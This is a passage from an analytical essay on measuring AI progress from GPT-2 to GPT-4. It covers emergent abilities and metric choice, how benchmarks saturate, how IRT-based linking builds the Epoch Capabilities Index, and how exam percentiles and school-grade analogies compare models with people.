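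chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

If three models get each token right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, they get 3%, 17% and 59% of five-token answers entirely right, which looks like an ability switching on. The expected number of wrong tokens per answer falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. These percentages assume that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they are not, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

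Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sudden rise disappeared when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens. It also disappeared when they added test questions, because the small models got a few problems right, too few to show up in a short test. They then examined published claims about BIG-bench, the source of many of Wei's cases. More than 92% of its emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exactly matching answer and one that counts only whether the model's top choice is correct. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

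Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell with model size even among small models whose scores had not improved. But they argued that all-or-nothing marking could not fully explain the sudden rises in scores, since some occur on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored multiple-choice tests with the Brier score, the squared error between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. When they used it for Google's LaMDA models, the sudden rises disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes that choice of metric. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the same option averages a Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always splits its probability evenly averages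 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks twice as good, although neither has learned anything about the questions. A smooth Brier curve may therefore show small models becoming less overconfident while they still can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and concludes that some abilities appear once pre-training loss falls below a certain point, even on continuous metrics.

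Later work gives some support to both sides. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities come from a mix of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from the examples in the prompt. That would explain why GPT-2 rose above the floor on MMLU after some practice with the format. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, attributes some reported cases of emergence to metrics but also cites sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations.

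Those sharp changes, however, occur during single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, as a small model trains. The claim about emergence, by contrast, is based on comparing finished models of different sizes. Abrupt reorganisation during training is therefore good evidence that sudden change can be real, but weak evidence that any happened between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

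Who is right matters less than one might expect for measuring the jump. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that progress looks smooth when one counts wrong tokens, a smooth curve is not necessarily a scale with equal steps. Someone who needs a correct invoice total gains nothing from a model that gets four of the five digits right and a lot from one that gets all five, so exact-match scoring describes their situation better than counting wrong tokens does. The jump has a different shape under each metric, and the choice between them depends on what the scores are for.

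### The mix of questions

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions in proportions their builders choose. If the invented models take a benchmark of 80 easy, 10 middling and 10 hard questions drawn from the three tests, they average 40.5%, 81.7% and 94.3%, and the first step looks more than three times as big as the second. If the mix is changed to 10 easy, 10 middling and 80 hard questions, the averages become 5.7%, 18.3% and 59.5%, and the second step looks more than three times as big as the first.

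A benchmark magnifies progress at the difficulty level where its questions cluster and shrinks it elsewhere. Builders tend to cluster questions just beyond what current models can do. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU because models had matched people on two earlier benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release. Such a benchmark magnifies the progress that comes next and hides the progress that came before, because earlier models all score near the floor.

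Benchmark builders can't fix this by arranging questions from easy to hard, because difficulty for people poorly predicts difficulty for models. GPT-3 scored 47.4% on MMLU's college medicine and 35.0% on its college mathematics, but only 29.9% on elementary mathematics. Its subject scores ranged from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy. An MMLU with more politics and less chemistry would have shown a smaller gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

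Similar questions on a benchmark also distort the size of the jump. A model whose score on a 300-problem maths test rises by 20 percentage points solves 60 more problems. It may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one technique that those 60 problems need.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on a test's mix of ordinary and hard problems. Suppose one model solves 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, while another solves 60% and 5%. If four-fifths of the problems are ordinary, the second model scores higher, 49% to 36%, but if four-fifths are from the hardest group, the first does, 24% to 16%.

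### How quickly tests now fill up

On the logistic curve, a test whose questions are all equally hard can distinguish models over about six units of ability, between scores of 5% and 95%. Models cross that range sooner when progress is faster.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, was too hard for the models of 2023. Epoch AI gives 28% for a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, both barely above the 25% expected from guessing. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87%. GPT-4 therefore scored only 3 points higher than GPT-3.5 on this benchmark, while the next two years brought a gain of 56 points. On MMLU, OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4, a difference of 16 points, which left later models at most 13.6 points to gain.

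Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. GPT-4o scored 0% in 2024, and GPT-5 scored 25% in August 2025. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a group of 50 especially difficult problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 scores went from near the floor to the ceiling in about 14 months, while the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years.

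Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Where an error affected the official answer, a correct solution would have been marked wrong, so the old version's ceiling was probably well below 100%. The 5% and the 97.6% also come from different sets of problems, so the difference between them is approximate.

If GPT-4o scored nothing on FrontierMath, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 would surely have done no better, so the jump would measure zero on that test. Tests from GPT-2's time have a ceiling instead. Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score had saturated before GPT-5 came out. To compare the jump with later progress, researchers therefore have to link several tests through models tested on more than one, and infer a single ability score for each model.

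## Joining many benchmarks into one capability scale

The method of linking tests through shared test-takers comes from chess ratings, where two players may never have played each other, and school exams, where pupils may take different tests.

### Ratings from wins and losses

Suppose Ann beats Ben in two chess games out of three, Ben beats Cara just as often, and Ann has never played Cara. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a model that gives each player a strength, s, and sets the odds of a win equal to the ratio of two strengths:

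odds that A beats B = s_A / s_B

Suppose Ann is twice as strong a player as Ben, and Ben is twice as strong as Cara. Ann is then four times as strong as Cara and should beat her four times out of five, ignoring draws. This works only if a single number describes each player. If Cara had a style that troubled only Ann, the prediction would be wrong, and the results of the other games would not show it.

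Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, put the same model on a logarithmic scale. If R is a player's rating, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A gain of 120 Elo points roughly doubles a chess player's odds of beating a given opponent, whether the player is a beginner or a champion, so Elo is an interval scale. Those odds are close to what people mean by being good at chess. The chatbot leaderboard on which GPT-4 gained nearly 100 points works in much the same way, but it uses people's preferences instead of wins.

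### From opponents to questions

Item response theory (IRT) models a student answering a question as a match between two players. A correct answer counts as a win for the student, and the question's difficulty corresponds to the opponent's strength. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed, the chance of a correct answer follows the logistic curve from the example of three models and three tests. This is Elo's formula in other units, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 Elo points.

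Most versions also give each question a slope, because some questions separate strong students from weak ones more sharply than others. A badly worded question that good students often misread has a shallow slope. Slopes make the model more realistic, but one more unit of ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by more on some questions than on others. In Rasch's version, the factor is the same for every question.

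Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question and its score as a mark between 0 and 1:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score of model m on benchmark b.
- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%.
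- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the same logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Researchers know only the scores. A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce them best.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents an index built on this formula, illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model has to gain about 35 index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it has to gain about 13.

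Ho and colleagues worked with whole benchmarks, so they could include tests whose individual answers nobody has published. Their result therefore also depends on how benchmark builders group their questions. MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions count as one item, but would count as two if someone split them into two benchmarks.

### A linking chain by hand

An invented example has three models and two tests, both with a slope of 1 for now. Early has taken only the easy test, Late only the hard one, and Bridge both.

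| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 27% | |
| Bridge | 88% | 12% |
| Late | | 73% |

1. Set the difficulty of the easy test to 0. Something has to serve as the zero, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged.
2. Convert the easy scores to log odds. Early's 27% becomes −1 and Bridge's 88% becomes 2. Since the difficulty is 0, these are the two models' capabilities.
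3. Bridge's 12% on the hard test becomes −2, so Bridge lies 2 units below that test's difficulty, which must be 4.
4. Late's 73% becomes 1, so Late lies 1 unit above the hard test, at 5.

Early and Late are 6 units apart, although they have no test in common. Giving them each other's tests would have revealed little, because the formula predicts that Early would score 0.7% on the hard test and Late 99.3% on the easy one.

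The whole chain depends on Bridge's 12% score on the hard test, which is six correct answers if the test had 50 questions. If Bridge had answered only three correctly, the hard test and Late would both be 0.75 units higher on the scale.

The slope matters more. Suppose the hard test has a slope of 2. Bridge's log odds of −2 then mean that its capability is only 1 unit below the test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Late is half a unit above that, at 3.5. The distance from Bridge to Late shrinks from 3 units to 1.5 without any change in the scores. Another model that took both tests could help determine the slope, but the difference would be hard to detect. If its capability were 1.5, it would score 7.6% on the hard test with a slope of 1 and 4.7% with a slope of 2. On 50 questions, that is about four correct answers versus two.

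### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits the formula to all the available scores at once, so many chains support each model's position. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. An earlier edition, described in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. A complete table would have held 5,733 scores, so about four-fifths were missing.

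Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling hardly help to place the model on the scale. The fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate. It uses no information about release dates or training compute, so if the index rises steadily with either, that pattern is not built into the formula.

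The scale's zero and unit are conventions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Ho and colleagues instead fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande at 0 and its slope at 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. Ratios of scores are meaningless because the zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius. Scores can also shift when Epoch AI changes the data. Llama 3 70B has an ECI of 121.8 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 119.1 in another.

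Some of the real links look like Bridge's. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM-8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for the AIME competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the practice papers and 25% on FrontierMath. These three tests seem to link the models of 2023 to those of 2025. But Epoch AI lists only five models with scores on both GSM-8K and the practice papers, and they scored 82–92% on GSM-8K and 1–7% on the practice papers. Other benchmarks also connect the earlier models to the later ones, so the index doesn't rest on these five models alone.

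### Can GPT-3 and GPT-2 be placed on it?

The standard index leaves out models from before 2023 because few of them have enough scores. For a study of trends, Epoch AI relaxed its rules to include older models with as few as three scores, which extended the index back to December 2021. It dropped the only two data points from 2019 and 2020.

The extended index leaves out the original GPT-3 but includes a post-trained version, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. InstructGPT has an ECI of 104.6 (90% interval 80.0 to 111.7), and GPT-4 has 125.8 (114.6 to 132.7). The best estimate of the difference is 21 points, but comparing opposite ends of the two intervals gives a range of 3 to 53.

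Ho and colleagues also tried including older models. They represent GPT-3 by text-davinci-001, another version trained to follow instructions, and estimate scores of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In Epoch AI's extended index, which uses nearly the same method, it is only 1.1 times as large. Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates for early models are especially unreliable because the data are sparse.

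GPT-2 has no position in either version. Of its published scores, only those on LAMBADA and MMLU are from benchmarks in the index, and the MMLU score came after fine-tuning. Anyone can download GPT-2 and run it on more tests, but the results would help place it only if slightly later models had also taken those tests without reaching the ceiling.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 have scores on some of the same benchmarks, which allows a rough estimate by hand. With all slopes set to 1, no solved examples in the prompts and a correction for guessing, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is 0.6 units on LAMBADA, 1.3 on CoQA and 1.5 on Winograd. The same calculation gave 0.9 to 3.6 units for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, depending on the test. The whole jump would therefore be between 1.5 and 5.1 units. This range assumes equal slopes, which can't be checked with so few scores. The index can roughly measure the step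 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it doesn't cover the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

### Are the steps equal?

Critics mostly accept the index's ranking of models. But a unit must represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, and they doubt that an index point does.

One objection is that the logistic curve determines how far apart the models are. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it makes a rise from 50% to 60% worth 0.4 units and a rise from 85% to 95% worth 1.2. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the two rises equal. It predicted scores left out of the fit about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. So we can't tell from the data whether the later gain is three times as large as the earlier one or the same size. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, which is more realistic,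 the scores would determine little beyond the models' ranking. IQ points have the same weakness. Test makers assume that intelligence follows a bell curve and space the points to match, so the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 115 and 130 by definition.

The index also depends on tests designed to separate the models of the day. A test that does this well has a steep slope. In the example with Bridge and Late, doubling the slope of the hard test halved the distance between the two models. The fit estimates slopes, but it can distinguish a large improvement in models from a more sensitive test only by assuming that all benchmark curves have the same shape. Critics calculate that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The fit pulls slopes towards a common value to keep them stable, and without that pull the ratio is about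 2. If the pull hides some of the steepness of newer tests, the fit will count the difference as extra capability.

Another objection is that the meaning of "general capability" may have drifted. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Reasoning models appeared that year, but so did many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. A scale built from the available tests would then give more weight to reasoning and overstate how fast models that are good at it pulled ahead.

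Independent evidence suggests that a single number misses some differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single scale with separate ones for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts withheld scores much better than a single scale does. But with only 6% of the scores in its table available, repeated runs produced different sets of scales until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family probably improves on the last.

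The older question-answering tests are a particular problem for measuring the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, since early models took tests of this kind. For the eight benchmarks that define that scale most purely, the latest results come from models of mid-2024 or earlier, and no frontier model has ever taken them. Comparing GPT-3 with a model from 2026 therefore requires linking them through models in between, and the ability being measured may change along the way.

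Even if researchers solved all of these problems and built a set of benchmarks with equal slopes, the index would have equal steps only in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. A student who gets six out of ten on a maths test has 2.25 times the odds of a friend who gets four, but we wouldn't conclude that the student is 2.25 times as good at maths. The odds of winning are a better measure of skill in chess, because being good at chess is almost entirely about winning, while answering exam questions is only one sign of being good at maths.

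Education researchers face a similar difficulty when they link school tests across grades. An eight-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully take the same test, so testers include some of the same questions in the tests for neighbouring grades and use them to link all the grades in a chain. Depending on the statistical method, the same children can appear to learn faster or more slowly as they get older, and little outside the tests shows which result is right. Education researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI has about 40 benchmarks and fewer than 200 models.

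### Replies and cross-checks

Epoch AI concedes in its *FAQ* that individual ECI values mean nothing by themselves and that the scale is arbitrary. It says that a ten-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. This leaves the narrower claim that points are equal steps in the capability the index measures. That claim still depends on the logistic curve, as does Epoch AI's reading of a steeper trend as faster progress, because a different curve could change the trend's shape.

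The best cross-check uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long people need for it. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested, then used it to predict the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation. Scores on single benchmarks usually explained less, with a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks that had enough data.

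This is good evidence that joining benchmarks captures something real, but it doesn't settle the spacing. The fitted relationship is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimate convert to about 0.4 minutes for GPT-3, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 156 minutes for GPT-5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when measured in capability, but about 40 times as large when measured in minutes. Both scales rank the models the same way and fit the same data, so neither the ranking nor the fit can show which scale has equal steps.

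Epoch AI also found an acceleration in METR's results, of about 40% in October 2024, compared with 90% for the ECI in April. Critics answer that METR also combines short software tasks with longer ones, which may separate models more sharply, so the same artefact could appear in both measures. They add that WeirdML alone shows no acceleration. Neither side has enough data to settle this.

The ranking is much more secure. When Epoch AI refitted the index with the extra early models, the largest change in rank was from 97th to 102nd. Ho and colleagues changed which benchmark set the zero and unit, and the estimates moved only slightly. They also refitted the index 100 times with random groups of benchmarks removed, and in 95% of the fits the best models still improved by 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, close to the main estimate of 0.55. Critics agree on the broad order and find that ECI values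 correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks.

Developers may train for the benchmarks they advertise, which would inflate some scores. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing benchmarks that leading laboratories had publicly reported with ones they had not. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months' progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. The test leaves out older benchmarks, so it provides little evidence against inflation on the benchmarks that GPT-3 and GPT-4 have in common.

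### Progress on the joined scale

Ho and colleagues used their scale to estimate how much better methods have contributed to progress. They assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family differ in size but share the same training methods. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.3 units a year. Dividing that by k implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, or by half in a little under five months. That is at the fast end of the range from the 2024 study of algorithmic progress, which measured loss and put the halving time at 4.5 to 14.3 months. The new estimate is rough, with plausible values ranging from no improvement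 to a 50-fold improvement each year.

The formula can test the early end of the scale. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, so compute alone should have raised capability by 0.168 × ln 67, or 0.71 units. Ho and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.61 units between the two models, which leaves none of the gain to attribute to nearly three years of better methods. Since k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families, the gain from compute could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.84 units. Either the scale understates the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or the gain from compute was different for those models.

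They also tested whether the scale could detect a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also indicated an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, so a single detection would need support from other evidence.

### Rating the questions instead

Another way to join tests is to rate each question by what it demands, without looking at which models get it right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. A language model used the rubrics to give each question a level on every scale, and the annotated questions form a set called ADeLe. The researchers then tested 15 language models on questions from 63 tasks. A model's ability on each scale depends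 on how demanding the questions can become before it starts to fail, so each model gets a profile rather than a single number.

The levels were better than methods that learned from the text of the questions at predicting which questions a model would get right, especially on tasks and benchmarks outside the data used to make the predictions.

Rated demands avoid some of the problems with the ECI. A question keeps its level when stronger models arrive, so builders can't shift the scale by writing tests that suit the latest models. GPT-2 and a 2026 model could also appear on one scale without a chain of models between them, as long as the questions each answered had ratings. But the spacing between levels is still a matter of judgement. The people who write a rubric decide what separates level 2 from level 3 and level 4 from level 5, and accurate predictions don't prove that those two steps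 are the same size.

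## Comparing the models with people

A point on a capability index means little to people outside the field, but most of them have some idea of what a child, a law student or an educated adult can do. Forecasters have therefore also estimated the size of the jump by asking which people each model resembles.

### The school-grade scale

The best-known attempt is Aschenbrenner's. In Situational Awareness he likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and for each one he lists what impressed people at the time:

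- GPT-2 could write a semi-coherent story about unicorns in the Andes, though only in a carefully chosen sample. It could barely count to five, and its summaries of articles were hardly better than three sentences taken at random.
- GPT-3 could use an invented word in a new sentence, write basic poetry, take turns telling a story and produce very simple code.
- GPT-4 could make rough numerical estimates and beat the vast majority of high-schoolers on most tests.

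Leopold Aschenbrenner calls comparisons between AI models and people "difficult and flawed" and says that GPT-4 is much better than smart high-schoolers at some tasks and can't yet do others. But he also uses one to describe the size of the jump he forecasts by 2027, which he expects to be another jump from preschooler to high-schooler, so his forecast has the same flaws.

One flaw in Aschenbrenner's comparison is how he matches models to children. He asks what would have been impressive for a preschooler, but a preschooler who wrote a paragraph about the Civil War would be a prodigy. The preschooler label reflects how far GPT-2 exceeded people's expectations of a machine in 2019, rather than what a typical four-year-old can do. He cites no test that both GPT-2 and preschoolers took, so any check has to rely on tasks whose difficulty for children is obvious. The exam results below come from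 OpenAI.

| Model | Task | Result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Writing a page of prose | Fairly coherent after a few tries | Few preschoolers can write a sentence |
| GPT-2 | Answering questions about documents (CoQA) | Score of 55 | Few preschoolers can read |
| GPT-2 | Counting to five | Often failed | Many four-year-olds can do it |
| GPT-4 | AMC 10, a maths competition for pupils up to tenth grade | 30 out of 150 | 6th to 12th percentile of entrants |
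| GPT-4 | AP English Literature, a college-level exam for high-schoolers | 2 out of 5 | 8th to 22nd percentile |
| GPT-4 | AP English Language | 2 out of 5 | 14th to 44th percentile |

The AMC 10 result is worse than it looks. The exam has 25 questions with five options each, and a correct answer earns 6 points and a blank earns 1.5. Guessing at random therefore earns 30 points on average, while leaving every question blank earns 37.5. On both English exams, GPT-4 got the same grade as GPT-3.5.

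Aschenbrenner attributes most of GPT-4's gaps to "hobbling" and says the raw intelligence is mostly there. He may be right about some of these gaps. But then he is comparing GPT-2 as people actually used it (the "preschooler") with what GPT-4 might become after more work (the "smart high-schooler").

### Whether the grades are equal steps

American preschoolers are about 3 to 5 years old, elementary schoolers 6 to 11 and high-schoolers 14 to 18. If each model sits in the middle of its range, GPT-3 is 4.5 years ahead of GPT-2, and GPT-4 is 7.5 years ahead of GPT-3. But the labels also allow GPT-2 to be a 3-year-old, GPT-3 an 11-year-old and GPT-4 a 14-year-old, which makes the steps 8 years and 3 years. The word "smart" also ranks GPT-4 within its age group, while the other two labels include no such ranking. A year of school doesn't stand for a fixed amount of learning either, as the trouble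 with linking tests across grades showed.

Aschenbrenner also says that AI is progressing at roughly three times the pace of child development. Going from 4 to 17 in four years is about that pace. Another four years would make the model 30, but a 30-year-old isn't ahead of a 17-year-old in the way that a 17-year-old is ahead of a 4-year-old. At this point Aschenbrenner switches from school grades to career stages, namely PhDs and experts.

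Psychologists met the same problem a century ago. Early intelligence tests gave each child a mental age, the age at which an average child did equally well. Mental age worked badly for adults, whose scores stop rising with age. In 1939, David Wechsler published a test that scored adults by their standing among people of similar age. Exam percentiles similarly score AI models by their standing among human test-takers.

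### From percentiles to standard deviations

A candidate at the 84th percentile has scored higher than 84% of the people who took the exam. Because most people score near the middle, a few extra correct answers raise an average candidate's percentile much more than a top candidate's.

Statisticians usually correct for this by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, and measuring distance in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The 50th percentile is the average, the 84th is 1 SD above it, the 98th is about 2 above and the 99.9th about 3. If z(p) is the number of SDs above average at percentile p, then

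gain in SDs = z(new percentile) − z(old percentile)

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt applies this method to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-3.5 scored at the 40th percentile, or 0.25 SDs below average, and GPT-4 without images scored at the 83rd, or 0.95 SDs above average, a gain of 1.2 SDs. He leaves out images because GPT-3.5 couldn't accept them. The last column of the table shows the same method applied to the results with images.

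| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, no images | GPT-4, images | Greenblatt's gain (SDs) | Gain with images (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 40th | 83rd | 88th | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| SAT reading | 87th | 93rd | 93rd | 0.5 (both SAT parts) | 0.5 (both SAT parts) |
| SAT maths | 70th | 89th | 89th | | |
| GRE quantitative | 25th | 62nd | 80th | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 96th | 99th | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The average gain is about 1.0 SDs without images and 1.4 SDs with them, so its size again depends on which version of GPT-4 one means. The GRE verbal figure is also uncertain, because GPT-4 with images scored one point below the maximum, where rounding to a whole percentile can shift the result by 0.4 SDs.

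Greenblatt also gives 1.9 SDs for AP calculus, but this figure is very imprecise because AP grades run only from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5's grade put it between the bottom and the 7th percentile, and GPT-4's put it between the 43rd and the 59th. The gain could be as little as 1.3 SDs, and it has no upper limit because a candidate at the very bottom could be any distance below the others.

GPT-4's gains vary even more on the exams Greenblatt doesn't use. It gained nothing on GRE writing, about 2.6 SDs on the bar exam by OpenAI's percentiles, and at least 2.8 on a biology olympiad paper. An SD also means something different on each exam, because different groups take them, such as law school applicants, graduate applicants and biology enthusiasts. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes such groups and calls his method messy.

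### Standard deviations per order of magnitude

To get a rate of progress, Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5, and he summarizes the exam results as "around 1 SD per OOM". Strictly, a gain of 1 SD over 1 to 1.5 OOMs is 0.7 to 1.0 SD per OOM.

Greenblatt's working figure is 1.2 SDs per OOM, which he describes as maybe a bit above 1, "with huge error bars". He also draws on several other comparisons. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the one before by about 1 SD in competitive programming and on AIME, with perhaps ten times more reinforcement learning each time. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, suggests 2 to 4 SDs per OOM. Human brains suggest even more. People whose brains are 12% larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests, and a tenfold increase in size is about 20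 such steps, which would give 6 SDs. Greenblatt gives the brain comparison little weight and lists reasons why it could be too high or too low, but says that it raises his estimate.

He uses the rate to ask how far AI could surpass the best human researchers, but it can also be applied to past progress. By Aschenbrenner's count, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute, which would be 5.4 to 7.2 SDs at 1.2 SDs per OOM. At 0.7 SDs per OOM, the rate that the exams alone could support, it would be as little as 3 SDs.

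No exam can check this. GPT-4 without images scored about 1 SD above the average LSAT candidate, so a jump of 5.4 to 7.2 SDs would put GPT-2 between 4.4 and 6.2 SDs below average. At 4.4, about one candidate in 185,000 would do worse, and at 6.2, about one in 3.5 billion. GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's scores and percentiles imply that the average LSAT score is about 151 and 1 SD is about 10 points, so the lowest possible score, 120, is only about 3 SDs below average. GPT-2 and a preschooler who ticked boxes at random would both score 120, so the exam couldn't show whether they are alike.

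Comparison with people also has an upper limit. Greenblatt guesses that human variation ends at 7 to 9 SDs above the median of a profession. He estimates that in a field of 2 million people, someone 7 SDs above the median would be the best from about 400,000 Earths. A second jump of the same size, starting from GPT-4's position on the LSAT, would end 6.4 to 8.2 SDs above the median, where there would be nobody to compare the model with.

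Even within the human range, it isn't clear that SDs are the right steps. Greenblatt also suggests that each OOM might improve a model's rank in a profession 20-fold. In the field of 2 million people he considers, someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, at 2 SDs 50,000th, at 3 SDs 2,700th and at 4 SDs 63rd. Going from 1 to 2 SDs therefore improves the rank 6-fold, but going from 3 to 4 improves it 43-fold. Greenblatt prefers SDs overall but thinks that rank may work better around the very best people.

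### Which people?

The bar exam shows how much a model's percentile depends on the comparison group. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which American states use to license lawyers, and put this at about the 90th percentile, compared with the 10th for GPT-3.5. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, tried to trace the percentile's source. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The closest explanation was a footnote mentioning a chart from a recent sitting, in a draft paper by the people who had run GPT-4's simulated exam.

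Charts from Illinois that circulate online put a bar exam score of 300 at the 90th percentile, but they cover the February sitting. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. On a July chart, GPT-4 is at about the 68th percentile.

Martínez then estimated its standing among people taking the exam for the first time. Official data gave him an average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and the organisers scale the essay half to match, so he took 287.6 as the average total. He inferred the SD from the share of first-timers who pass. If x is the pass mark, μ the average and z the number of SDs from the average that corresponds to the pass rate, then

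SD = (x − μ) / z

The same curve, cut off at the pass mark, let him compare GPT-4 with only those who passed.

| Compared with | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeating | about 90th | |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 but questioned how the graders arrived at the essay score of 140. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers behind the original exam reject his conclusion. The dispute over grading doesn't change the fact that a percentile always depends on a comparison group.

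The gap between the two models depends less on the comparison group than GPT-4's own position does. GPT-3.5 scored 213, which is 85 points below GPT-4. Martínez's figures imply a standard deviation of very roughly 28 points for the February candidates and 34 for the first-timers, which makes the gap about 3.0 and 2.5 SDs respectively. Among those who passed, though, the gap has no defined size, because GPT-3.5 scored below the pass mark and therefore below everyone in the group.

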